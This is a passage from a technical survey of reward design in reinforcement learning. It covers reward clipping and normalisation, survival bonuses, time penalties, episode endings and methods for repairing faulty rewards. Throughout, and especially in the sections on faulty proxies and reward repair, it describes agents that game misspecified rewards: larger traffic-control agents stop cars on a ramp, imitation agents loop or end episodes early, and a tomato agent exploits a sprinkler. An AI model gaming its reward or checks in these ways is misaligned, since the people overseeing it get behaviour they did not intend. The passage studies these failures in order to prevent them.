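Counting rewards works reasonably well in many games, but it is a poor way to measure harm. Suppose a self-driving car loses 100 for a collision and 1 for a scrape. After clipping, it loses 1 for either, so one collision scores better than two scrapes. Raising the collision penalty to 1,000 makes no difference, because clipping cuts it back to 1. Clipping also changes the acceptable risk. If a completed trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and the only other outcome is a collision, driving is worthwhile when the chance of completing the trip is above 100/110, or about 91 per cent. Clipping lowers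 that threshold to 50 per cent.

Clipping can also undo a repair. A time penalty of 0.1, a delivery bonus of 10 and a crash penalty of 20 put the delivery robot's three outcomes in the right order. The table shows the undiscounted returns after each kind of clipping.

| Behaviour | No clipping | Clipped to between −1 and 1 | Sign only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at step 8 | 9.2 | 0.3 | −6 |
| Stand idle for 100 steps | −10 | −10 | −100 |
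| Crash at step 2 | −20.2 | −1.1 | −2 |

Clipping to a range ranks crashing above idling again, the fault that the larger crash penalty had corrected. Keeping only the sign also ranks crashing above delivering, because every step now has the same penalty as a crash. Dividing all the rewards by 21 first would bring them within the range and prevent the first problem, but not the second. As with clipped shaping terms, the order changes because clipping shrinks large rewards but not small ones.

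### Normalising the predictions instead of the rewards

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to remove clipping from Atari agents while keeping the benefit of a common scale. Their method, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards unchanged and normalises the targets, which are the numbers the network learns to predict. It tracks the targets' mean μ and spread σ, trains the network to predict (target − μ)/σ, and converts the output back to the original scale as μ + σ × output.

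Whenever μ and σ change, the program adjusts the last layer of the network so that the recovered estimates stay the same. Suppose μ = 0, σ = 1 and the output for some action is 5, so the estimate is also 5. If μ rises to 20 and σ to 10, an output of 5 would give an estimate of 70. Changing the output to −1.5 keeps the estimate at 5, since 20 + 10 × (−1.5) = 5. The program undoes both the shift and the scaling before it compares actions, so neither changes the goal, even in a task that ends.

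The researchers tested Pop-Art on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, an improved version of DQN. They trained one agent on clipped rewards, one on raw rewards, and one on raw rewards with Pop-Art. With raw rewards alone, the typical size of a training update varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate could suit them all. Clipping reduced this factor to almost 10,000, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than 100.

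After training, the researchers ran the best agent in each game for 100 episodes and compared the scores. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, Pop-Art's median advantage was 0.4 points and its mean advantage was 34. Despite the small median, the differences in some games were large.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Clipping | Pop-Art |
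|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipped rewards treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the agent with Pop-Art hunted ghosts. In Time Pilot, the agent with clipped rewards shot at anything that moved. The agent with Pop-Art quickly shot the mothership, which earned many points and took it to the next level, but it scored less over a whole game than the agent with clipped rewards. The researchers partly attributed the lower score to the discount factor of 0.99, which made the agents ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. Because of this discounting, the agent's return differed from the game score even without clipping.

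In Star Gunner, Chopper Command and Wizard of Wor, the Pop-Art agent scored less than random play. Its reward was the game's own points, so it probably failed to learn rather than pursued a different goal. The experiment can't confirm this because the reward and the learning method changed together. An agent with both clipping and Pop-Art would have helped separate the two effects.

### Why clipping still helped

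Hessel and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm, averaging eight training runs for each of the 57 games. They replaced several components tuned for Atari. Their agent used Pop-Art instead of clipping, and it learned its own discount factor, how long to repeat each action and how to process the raw screen images. They then restored the original components one at a time.

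Clipping was the only method that kept a significant advantage over its replacement. Training on raw rewards went very badly. In several games, including Centipede, Pop-Art scored much higher because the agent trained on clipped rewards got stuck in a poor policy. The researchers suggest that clipping does more than control the scale of rewards. Counting rewards rather than adding up their sizes may make many Atari games easier to learn, and clipping may also affect how an agent explores and how much risk it takes. They left these explanations for others to test.

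They also trained both agents, without further tuning, on 28 simulated control tasks such as walking and balancing. The agent with the learned components did much better than the one with the Atari devices. This supports learned components in general but is not evidence against clipping, because rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so clipping them to between −1 and 1 has no effect.

### Compressing large values

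Another replacement for clipping compresses large values without making them equal. Marintoro (2024), in *Clipping reward in Atari while using invertible transform*, gives the formula, which comes from Pohlen and colleagues:

h(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + εx,

where ε is a small positive number. The network learns to predict h of the return, and the program reverses h to recover the return itself. With ε = 0.001, a return of 25 becomes 4.1 and a return of 1,600 becomes 40.6, so a ghost is still worth more than a pellet.

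Because h always rises with x, it preserves the ranking of guaranteed outcomes, but it can change the ranking of gambles. The network learns the average of the compressed values, which is not the same as compressing the average. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a guaranteed loss of 10 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 2,000. The expected losses are 10 and 20, so the agent should accept the guaranteed loss. On the compressed scale, the guaranteed loss is −2.3 and the gamble averages about −0.46, so the gamble ranks higher. Compression therefore gives too little weight to rare disasters, which large penalties are usually meant to prevent.

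Marintoro also noticed that LightZero, an open-source library, used both this formula and reward clipping for Atari, so ghosts and pellets were worth the same again.

### Dividing by a running spread

Many programs instead normalise rewards by statistics that they update during training. The usual procedure at each step is as follows:

1. Multiply a running total by the discount factor and add the new reward.
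2. Update the variance of this total over all the steps so far.
3. Divide the new reward by the square root of that variance.
4. In some libraries, clip the result.

The procedure never subtracts the mean. *DeepRLHacks*, a set of notes from a 2017 talk by the researcher John Schulman, recommends scaling rewards but not shifting them, because a shift affects the agent's "will to live", as a living reward or a time penalty does. The notes also recommend computing the scale from all the data so far, because using only recent data can make performance collapse.

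Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, follows this rule. In November 2026, its code divided each reward by the running spread, without subtracting the mean or clipping. An earlier version of its documentation page *Reward Wrappers* stated that discounted returns would have a mean of 0, although the procedure it described only divided the rewards.

A worked example in Gymnasium's code confirms that the mean does not become zero. Over 100 steps of a simulated car task, normalisation changed the average reward from −0.034 to −0.160 and the spread from 0.029 to 0.278. The average grew about fivefold in magnitude and the spread about tenfold. A fixed divisor would have multiplied both by the same amount, so the divisor must have changed during the run. Once the divisor settles, dividing by it is a positive scaling and keeps the ranking. Until then, identical events at different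 times can earn different rewards. According to Gymnasium's documentation, the scaling will be wrong if the program has just started or the policy has recently changed.

As of April 2024, Stable-Baselines3 used the same division but then clipped the result to between −10 and 10 by default. *Extend and fix reward/return normalizations* (2023), a request for changes to the Tianshou library, criticises a limit of 10 that users could not adjust and that most of them probably did not know about.

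A limit of 10 can still cut a large penalty for a rare event. Suppose a crash earns −100 and ends the episode, and all other rewards are close to zero. If one step in 10,000 is a crash, the spread of the running total is about 1. Dividing by 1 leaves the crash at −100, and clipping then cuts it to −10. The other rewards are unchanged, so a crash counts for a tenth of what the designer intended. In this example, the limit takes effect whenever fewer than about one step in 100 is a crash. A larger penalty does not help, because it increases the spread in proportion.

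The developers of CleanRL, another library, encountered a penalty of this size in a car-racing game where dying gives a reward of −100. They found that normalising observations and rewards seemed to have a huge effect on how well a popular algorithm learned, probably because the range of rewards was so large. So normalisation can make such a task learnable, but a designer who also clips rewards should check how much of the penalty remains.

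*ppo norm* (2023) describes a program for training language models that rescales rewards around their mean. This preserves the mean but still adds a constant to every reward, unless the mean is 0 or the spread is already 1.

### Normalising each term separately

Dividing the whole reward by one number keeps the proportions between its terms, but dividing each term by its own spread changes them, because a term with weight w and spread σ ends up with weight w/σ.

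Suppose a car earns 1 for each metre of progress and loses 50 for each collision, so one collision cancels out 50 metres. Progress per trip has a spread of 20 metres. The car collides on one trip in 100, so the number of collisions per trip has a spread of about 0.1. The table shows the effect of normalising the two terms separately.

| Method | Reward per metre | Penalty per collision | Metres that cancel out one collision |
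|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Normalise each term, then apply the weights | 0.05 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Apply the weights, then normalise each term | 0.05 | 10 | 200 |

Neither method keeps the designer's trade-off of 50 metres. In the second row, the trade-off also changes as the car improves. If the collision rate drops to one trip in 10,000, the spread of collisions falls to about 0.01. One collision then cancels 100,000 metres, so the car becomes more cautious even though nobody has edited the reward.

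In the last row, the collision weight has no effect. Doubling it doubles the spread of the collision term, and the division cancels the change. Raising the collision penalty therefore won't repair this reward. Training programs that normalise rewards within groups of a language model's answers can have a similar problem.

There is still a case for normalising each term separately. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest it to stop one source of training updates from dominating the others, so that designers can weight them by importance instead of by their current size. This works if the designer means the weights to apply to normalised quantities. If the weights express a real exchange rate, such as metres per collision, the designer should fix the divisors before training and multiply each weight by its divisor to compensate.

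### Subtracting the average in a task that never ends

In a task with no end, subtracting a constant from every reward preserves the ranking of policies. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) show in *Reward Centering* that it can also make learning much easier. Their method keeps a running estimate of the average reward and subtracts it from each new reward.

This helps because every state's value includes the same large constant. Naik and colleagues describe an agent that goes round a loop of three states and earns 3 once per lap, an average of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the three values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A learning program has to get the shared 100 right in every state before it can detect the small differences between states. Centring removes the 100, leaving values of 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

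They tested centring on a task where an agent decides which jobs to accept when only a few servers are free. The agent learned less well as the discount factor approached 1, unless its rewards were centred. They then tried adding different constants, between −8 and 8, to all the rewards. The agent without centring behaved very differently depending on the constant, while the agent with centring was almost unaffected.

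Naik and colleagues warn against using reward centring in tasks that end. If an agent on a grid receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, centring would make every reward zero, so all policies would be equally good.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested reward centring on larger problems. They trained four algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks without episodes, and first measured the effect of adding 100 to every reward. With γ = 0.99, this adds 10,000 to the value of every state but doesn't change the ranking of policies. It still lowered final performance in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, and some agents ended up worse than random.

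Centring completely removed the harm from the added constant. It also tended to help when the researchers had added no constant, raising performance by an average of 9 to 158 per cent depending on the algorithm. The 158 per cent figure comes almost entirely from a single swimming task. On the other 14 tasks, that algorithm improved by an average of about 7 per cent.

### Counting falls as well as rewards

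These experiments measured game scores, average rewards and how quickly or accurately agents learned. None of them tested whether safety comparisons listed before the edit still held afterwards. A higher score in Centipede is no evidence that an edited reward function would still rank a collision below a scrape. Scores can also hide the effect of clipping. For their Atari tasks, Wan and colleagues treated the signs of the rewards as the true rewards. This removes the mismatch between training and evaluation, but it also makes it impossible to see any harm the clipping did.

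The researchers also recorded how often the robots had to restart, which offers some evidence on safety. In five of the tasks, the simulator puts the robot back at the start when it flips over or is about to fall. The version without episodes subtracts 10 from the reward for each restart and lets the robot go on collecting reward, while in the version with episodes the robot's return stops there. Over 10,000 steps with one algorithm, the trained humanoid robot restarted about 164 times if it had trained without episodes and 1.4 times if it had trained with them, although it collected more reward per step without episodes (8.0 compared with 6.2). Removing the episodes makes it legitimate to subtract the mean reward, but it also changes how heavily a fall is penalised.

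The designer can partly compensate by penalising restarts more heavily. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 100, the same humanoid's restarts fell from about 215 to 2, while its reward, excluding the penalty, stayed at about 7.6 per step. With the same algorithm and the same increase in penalty, a two-legged walking robot's average restarts rose from 76 to 198, but the number varied very widely between runs.

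## Experiments on survival bonuses, step penalties and episode endings

In Wan and colleagues' test, raising the penalty for a restart nearly eliminated the humanoid robot's falls. Designers often influence falls less directly, through a constant reward for each step or the value the training program gives to an ended episode. Experiments that change only one of these settings show how strongly each affects what an agent learns.

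### Three survival bonuses for a walking robot

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) varied the survival bonus of Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. The robot earns reward for moving forward and loses some for effort, collisions and joints near their limits. An episode ends if the robot falls. They trained it with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, with ten runs for each, and left the bonus out of every trained robot's score to make the comparison fair.

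The default survival bonus of 1 gave by far the best scores. With no bonus, walking was too hard to discover, and the robot learned to fall forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step.

It is not obvious why a large bonus should stop a robot from walking, since a robot that walks without falling collects the bonus too. The likely reason is that the bonus raises the cost of a fall, which forfeits all later bonuses. Suppose walking earns 1 per step on top of the bonus, and γ = 0.99, as in the experiment. The discounted returns are then:

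| Survival bonus | Stand still | Walk, with a 1% chance of falling at each step | Walk without falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100.5 | 200 |
| 5 | 500 | 302 | 600 |

Walking without falling is best in every row. But with a bonus of 5, walking beats standing still only if the robot falls less often than about once every 495 steps, compared with once every 99 for a bonus of 1. A robot that is still learning falls more often than that, so it does better to stand still and never gets the practice it needs. The study reports scores but not fall rates, so it can't confirm this explanation.

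The right bonus also depends on how the agent controls the robot. Reda and colleagues found that training got stuck more easily when the agent set target angles for the joints instead of forces, because one fixed set of angles keeps the robot standing and earning the bonus. They used one learning algorithm and fairly simple robots, and warn that other settings may give different results.

Later work still uses constant survival bonuses. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated body with muscles on a reward of 1 minus a cost for effort. Its episodes lasted 922 steps on average, against 935 for an agent that maximised survival alone, a difference within the margin of error. The constant 1 therefore already produced about as much survival as training could achieve. *HuMBLE* keeps the same survival constant when a robot moves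 from imitating human motion to learning to follow commands, so the bonus can change in size relative to the other reward terms without anyone editing it.

### Step penalties as a help and a hindrance

A step penalty can make a distant goal easier to find, as Koenig's analysis predicts. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tested whether sending the car back to the start at random moments speeds up learning in a harder version of MountainCar, where a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. With a penalty of 1 per step, the frequency of these resets made little difference over 2,048 trials per frequency, and the highest frequencies did slight harm. The researchers think this is because the penalty gives the agent information at every step, so finding the goal is no longer the obstacle. However, the car cannot crash, so the agent had no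 way to escape the penalty by failing.

The size of a step penalty can strongly affect learning. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024), a language model ranks the states of a task, and a program turns the rankings into a score for each state. An agent that receives this score at every step can exploit it, so the researchers subtracted a constant from each reward. On a small grid task, many of the constants they tried prevented the agent from learning a stable policy. The choice of constant mattered much less when the agent was rewarded for the change in score from one state to the next, which is similar to potential-based shaping. These results come from three runs per setting.

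### Living rewards hidden in imitation learning

In adversarial imitation learning, nobody writes the reward by hand. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given step came from an expert's demonstration and not from the agent. The agent earns more for steps with a higher D. Researchers commonly use one of three formulas:

- −log(1 − D), which is never negative;
- log D, which is never positive;
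- log D − log(1 − D), which can have either sign.

All three rewards rise with D, but they are not interchangeable. The usual programs give an ended episode a value of zero, so −log(1 − D), which is positive, acts partly as a survival bonus, and log D, which is negative, acts partly as a time penalty.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) illustrates the problem with an expert who takes one step forward and then a second to the goal. Under the positive formula, the reward might be 0.3 for the step forward, 0.477 for reaching the goal and almost nothing for going back. With γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal, as the expert does, returns 0.77. Stepping forward, back and forward again before finishing returns 1.06, because the agent collects the 0.3 twice.

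They also trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a discriminator that always gave D = 0.5, so the reward was a positive constant with no information about the expert. The agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. In Hopper, staying upright earns much of the score, so a constant living reward is enough to make imitation appear to work.

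With the same formula, the agent did not learn either of two simulated robot arm tasks from 600 human demonstrations. The arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another as quickly as possible.

### A learned reward for the ended state

Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the hidden zero reward after an episode ends with a learned one. Their program adds a marked state to the end of every finished episode, both the expert's and the agent's, and the discriminator scores this state like any other. If experts finish quickly, this state appears often in their data and earns a high reward, which repeats forever. With this change, the agent quickly learned both arm tasks.

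The reward formula that can give positive or negative values needed the same correction. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes an unskilled agent from an expert, so most rewards are negative. Agents often learned to end episodes early to avoid them.

A single learned reward shared by all episode endings cannot distinguish success from failure. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tested this on five grid tasks. Two, Empty and DoorKey, end early only when the agent reaches the goal. GoToDoor also ends early if the agent opens any of three wrong doors, RedBlueDoors if it opens the doors in the wrong order, and DistShift if it touches lava. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the agent completed the task.

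| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never positive | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Negative constant | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned reward for the ended state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Either sign | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

Agents whose rewards were never negative kept going until time ran out. An agent given a constant negative reward, which contains no information about the task, solved Empty every time and the lava task 65 per cent of the time. With the learned reward for the ended state, the agent opened the right door in GoToDoor on only 26 per cent of trials, about the same as picking one of the four doors at random.

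Jena and colleagues used three training runs for each method and their own version of Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, so the comparison between the two approaches is less certain than the effect of the reward's sign. They favour the "neutral" reward formula, which allows either sign. They show that if a perfect discriminator gives R for each expert action and −R for any other, neither looping nor stopping early can earn more than the expert's path. If it gives R or 0, looping can earn more than the expert's path whenever γ is above about 0.62.

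### Scoring well by accident

The neutral formula did badly in a later comparison. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested eight formulas on six simulated control tasks, with five expert demonstrations and five runs for each. A score near 1 means performance close to the expert's.

| Task | Does a fall end the episode? | Never negative | Never positive | Either sign |
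|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2D | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The reward formulas give different results only on tasks where a fall ends the episode, and on those tasks a reward for staying alive pushes the agent in the right direction. Where every episode has the same length, the sign of the reward makes almost no difference, as the theory predicts. The never-negative formula therefore scores well because its bias towards survival suits these robots, and its scores don't support Wang and Li's suggestion that this bias may be less widespread than researchers had thought.

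Even there, too large a constant hurt performance. A reward of e to the power D, which is always at least 1, scored about zero on Ant and 0.24 on Walker2D. A reward of D itself, which lies between 0 and 1, matched the expert on both. Wang and Li suspect that a guaranteed reward of at least 1, even for unconvincing steps, disrupts early training. This resembles the case of the robot that stood still to collect a bonus of 5.

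*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests designed to expose accidental success, since a bias that helps on one hurts on the other. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps, or leave for a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave as soon as possible.

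Three implementations of the same imitation algorithm each had 15 runs on every test. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. A researcher who used only EarlyTerm+ would have judged the first two perfect. A method that learns from preferences between clips varied between random and expert level from run to run. The clips were all the same length and so had equal total rewards, which left the learned reward at its random starting value.

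A designer could test a hand-written reward the same way, by running the training code on two small tasks, one where stopping early is right and one where it is wrong.

### Episodes that ended and episodes that were cut off

If the program treats a time limit that only interrupts training as a true ending, it values all later rewards at zero. This has the effect of a penalty or bonus that isn't in the reward function. With a living reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, continuing would be worth 100, so the cut-off works like a penalty of 100. With an endless time penalty of 0.1 per step, continuing would be worth −10, so the cut-off works like a bonus of 10.

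Kobayashi's experiments include a simulated arm called Reacher, whose episodes all have the same length, so adding 10 to every reward should not change the best policy. But with one learning algorithm, the arm's score fell from −6.3 to −15.2 when the program treated the time limit as an ending. When the program estimated the value of the final state as usual, the score was −7.3 without the added constant and −6.1 with it.

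Pardo and colleagues compared three ways of handling a time limit on a grid with two goals, which gave rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gave a reward of −1, staying put gave 0, and episodes stopped after three steps.

| Treatment of the time limit | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| An ending, with the remaining time hidden from the agent | Head for the nearest goal, even if it is too far to reach |
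| An ending, with the remaining time visible to the agent | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| An interruption, after which the task would continue | Head for the goal worth 50 |

The rewards were the same throughout. The last two policies are each correct for a different task, so the designer has to decide whether the deadline is part of the task.

A real deadline also changes which risks are worth taking. In another of their tasks, a car must reach an exit before time runs out. It can wait in a queue or overtake, which carries a 10 per cent chance of a collision. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to adjust how often it overtook. A Hopper agent with a visible deadline learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, because a fall after the limit did not reduce its reward. Without a visible clock or discounting, the Hopper stayed in place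 and collected its survival bonus.

When the task has no real deadline, treating the time limit as an interruption can greatly improve results. In an earlier version of the study, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper in episodes of 200 steps, then tested it for up to a million. Seven of the 40 agents trained this way reached a million steps, while the best of 40 standard agents reached 7,238. Reda and colleagues later confirmed the benefit with a different algorithm, especially for robots that often reach the time limit.

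According to Kobayashi, recent versions of benchmark environments had begun to distinguish time limits from other endings by 2023. The learning program still has to use that information, and the designer of a new environment has to label its endings correctly.

### Replacing a living reward with a time penalty

A designer who replaces a living reward with a time penalty should therefore check the episode endings as well as the per-step constant. If a cut-off is mislabelled as a true ending, the swap turns it from a loss into a gain for the agent. Each true ending also needs its own reward, since giving them all the same value can make a wrong ending as good as the right one.

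*Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) describes a way to set the reward for failure. Its agent loses 1 point of reward for each call to a computationally demanding simulator, up to a limit of L calls. The agent could avoid this penalty by never calling the simulator, so a failed episode also loses 1 point for each unused call, plus 1 more. Every failure then has a return of −L − 1, which is 1 below the lowest possible return for a success.

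For the delivery robot, with a time penalty of 0.1 per step and a limit of 100 steps, a similar rule would penalise each crash by the time penalties for the remaining steps plus a margin. With a margin of 1, an episode that ends in a crash returns −11 whenever the crash happens, so crashing early has no advantage and idling, at −10, is still better. The robot's observations must include the time step because the crash penalty depends on it. The margin also determines how much risk is acceptable. With a margin of 1, the robot would be indifferent between attempting a delivery and idling when the chance of success is only about 5 per cent.

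Another option is to penalise only bad endings, not individual steps. *ESPO* (2026), a method for training language models, does this when it stops a failing attempt early. Its designers argue that a per-step penalty that varied with the state would distort the model's value estimates. But a penalty on bad endings does not by itself define a task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander that a supervisor stops if it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground. The paper's method prevents this by keeping the agent close to an earlier policy that already contains some information about landing.

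These experiments don't show how often agents learn to fail early on hard tasks when the time penalty is realistic. Kobayashi's double pendulum learned to fail early under a penalty of 10 per step, which equalled the highest reward it could earn. The real robot that learned to overload its motors had no separate penalty for failing, and that result comes from three trials. In the imitation experiments, a discriminator produced the rewards, and no designer had set a crash penalty to offset them.

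None of the studies varied a small time penalty while keeping the crash penalty fixed on a task where agents seldom succeed. For the delivery robot, with a crash penalty of 5, crashing at step 2 in theory becomes better than idling once the time penalty exceeds about 0.051. Agents might start crashing near that point, or they might reach the goal often enough during training that they never learn to crash. An experiment to test this would have to vary both the time penalty and the difficulty of the delivery, and count early crashes separately from other failures.

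## Experiments on repairing rewards known to be wrong

Researchers test a repair by writing two rewards for the same task, a true reward that represents what the designer wants and a proxy with a deliberate fault. They train the agent on the proxy, with and without the repair, and measure its return under the true reward to see how much harm the fault does and how much of that harm the repair removes.

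### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine such pairs in four simulated tasks: steering self-driving cars through traffic, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the faults into three classes:

- Misweighting: the proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance.
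- Ontological: the proxy uses a different measure of the same goal, such as the average speed of cars instead of the average journey time.
- Scope: the proxy measures the right thing in only part of the task, such as speed on highways but not on local streets.

Among neural networks of many sizes trained on each proxy, larger networks tended to score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

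| Task | Fault in the proxy | Class | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No |
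| Pandemic | Political cost missing | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces financial cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

The sudden falls came with a change in behaviour. In one traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars that join a highway from a ramp, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the highway has far more cars than the ramp, but it also raised the average journey time. Testing only the small networks would not have revealed this behaviour.

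Wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, and the other faults did harm in four out of five. This is weak evidence that misweighting is safer, because the result depends on how wrong the researchers made each weight and how thoroughly the agent optimises the proxy. The Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Giving the agent finer control of its cars, or more test results during the pandemic, also tended to lower the true reward, with little effect on the proxy reward.

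In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly positively correlated, even where the agent did harm. Checking that two rewards agree on ordinary behaviour is therefore a poor test of a repair. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful agents automatically by measuring how far an agent's actions differed from those of a policy that people had judged acceptable. Each detector they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

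### Preference-based reward repair

Preference-based reward repair, the method from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also compares the trained agent with a known policy, but asks a person which behaviour is better. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill apply its learned correction, g, to each transition:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′).

The program repeats four steps:

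1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is the proxy alone.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy, such as an older controller or an imitation of a few demonstrations, and record trajectories from both.
3. Ask which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Fit a new correction to all the answers collected so far.

The trained policy tends towards behaviour that the proxy rewards too highly, so the comparisons concentrate on the faults that matter. The researchers construct a small example in which the agent chooses once among n options, and the proxy ranks a wrong option first and the best option second. A single comparison with the reference policy repairs this reward, while picking pairs at random takes n/2 comparisons on average.

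The program fits the correction by minimising the sum of three terms. R(A) is the repaired return of trajectory A, and g(A) is the total correction along it.

- The preference term is −log P for each pair, where P = 1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))) is the modelled probability that a person prefers A, the trajectory they did prefer, to B.
- For pairs that the proxy already orders correctly, the program adds λ times the average of g(A)² + g(B)², which discourages any correction.
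- For pairs that the proxy orders wrongly, it adds λ times the average of g(A)², where A is again the preferred trajectory. Lowering B costs nothing, so the program lowers overpaid behaviour before it raises anything else.

The researchers set λ to 10 divided by the number of correctly ordered pairs, so both penalties weaken as such pairs accumulate.

### One pair worked through

Under its original living reward, the delivery robot's return is 18 for delivering and 100 for wandering. A person prefers delivering, so the proxy ranks this pair incorrectly, and the pair's preference term is 82. Suppose the person has also judged standing idle better than crashing, which the proxy ranks correctly. The table compares some possible corrections, without discounting and with λ = 10.

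| Correction | Deliver / wander | Idle / crash | Preference term | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 / 100 | 100 / −3 | 82 | 0 |
| Add 87 to delivering | 105 / 100 | 100 / −3 | 0.007 | 75,690 |
| Take 87 off wandering | 18 / 13 | 100 / −3 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Take 1.1 off every step | 9.2 / −10 | −10 / −5.2 | 4.8 | 121,823 |

The program therefore removes the reward for wandering. The last row shows the familiar fix of replacing the living reward with a time penalty. It scores worst, mainly because it changes the return for idling by 110 even though the proxy already ranked idling correctly against crashing.

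This protection can also preserve rewards that are wrong. After the correction, idling still returns 100, so the next robot would stand still. The person would then prefer delivering to idling, and the program should lower the return for idling by more than 82. But idling also belongs to a pair that the proxy orders correctly, so the penalty discourages any change to its return. The penalty treats rewards as correct whenever they produce the correct order, but the return for idling is too high even though idling should rank above crashing. With one pair of each kind, the correction closes only about 0.1 of the gap of 82. With 41 pairs of each kind, it is just large enough to reverse the order, partly by raising the return for delivering.

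The program compares only the trained policy's behavior with the reference policy's, so it might never compare idling with crashing. If the robot wanders and the reference policy delivers slowly, the data contains no crashes, and nothing in it prevents the repair from changing how the reward ranks idling against crashing.

### Results in four tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks and on a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes.

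| Task | What the proxy gets wrong | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
| Insulin | Rewards low financial cost instead of low health risk | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Imitates a few simulated human drivers | 361 |
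| Tomatoes | Pays for visiting a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Waters only some tomatoes | 361 |

The experiments compared reward repair with five alternatives. Two learned a reward from preferences alone, and two learned a correction to the proxy reward using the ordinary preference term. The fifth trained on the unrepaired proxy but kept the agent close to the reference policy. The main results are averages over three training runs. After two updates, reward repair scored substantially higher than every alternative in three of the tasks. In traffic control, it only matched the better of the two methods that learned from preferences alone.

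The researchers later added six runs for each of the methods that learn from preferences. Reward repair then had a statistically significant lead over all of them in at least one round of every task except traffic. No alternative had a significant lead over it in any task after the comparisons began.

Both parts of the method contribute. With the ordinary preference term alone, performance was lower and less stable in all four tasks. On the tomato grid, that version learned to overvalue whatever the reference policy did, so the agent watered the same few tomatoes and ignored the rest. The two rival correction methods were still less efficient than reward repair when given the three-part loss, except in traffic.

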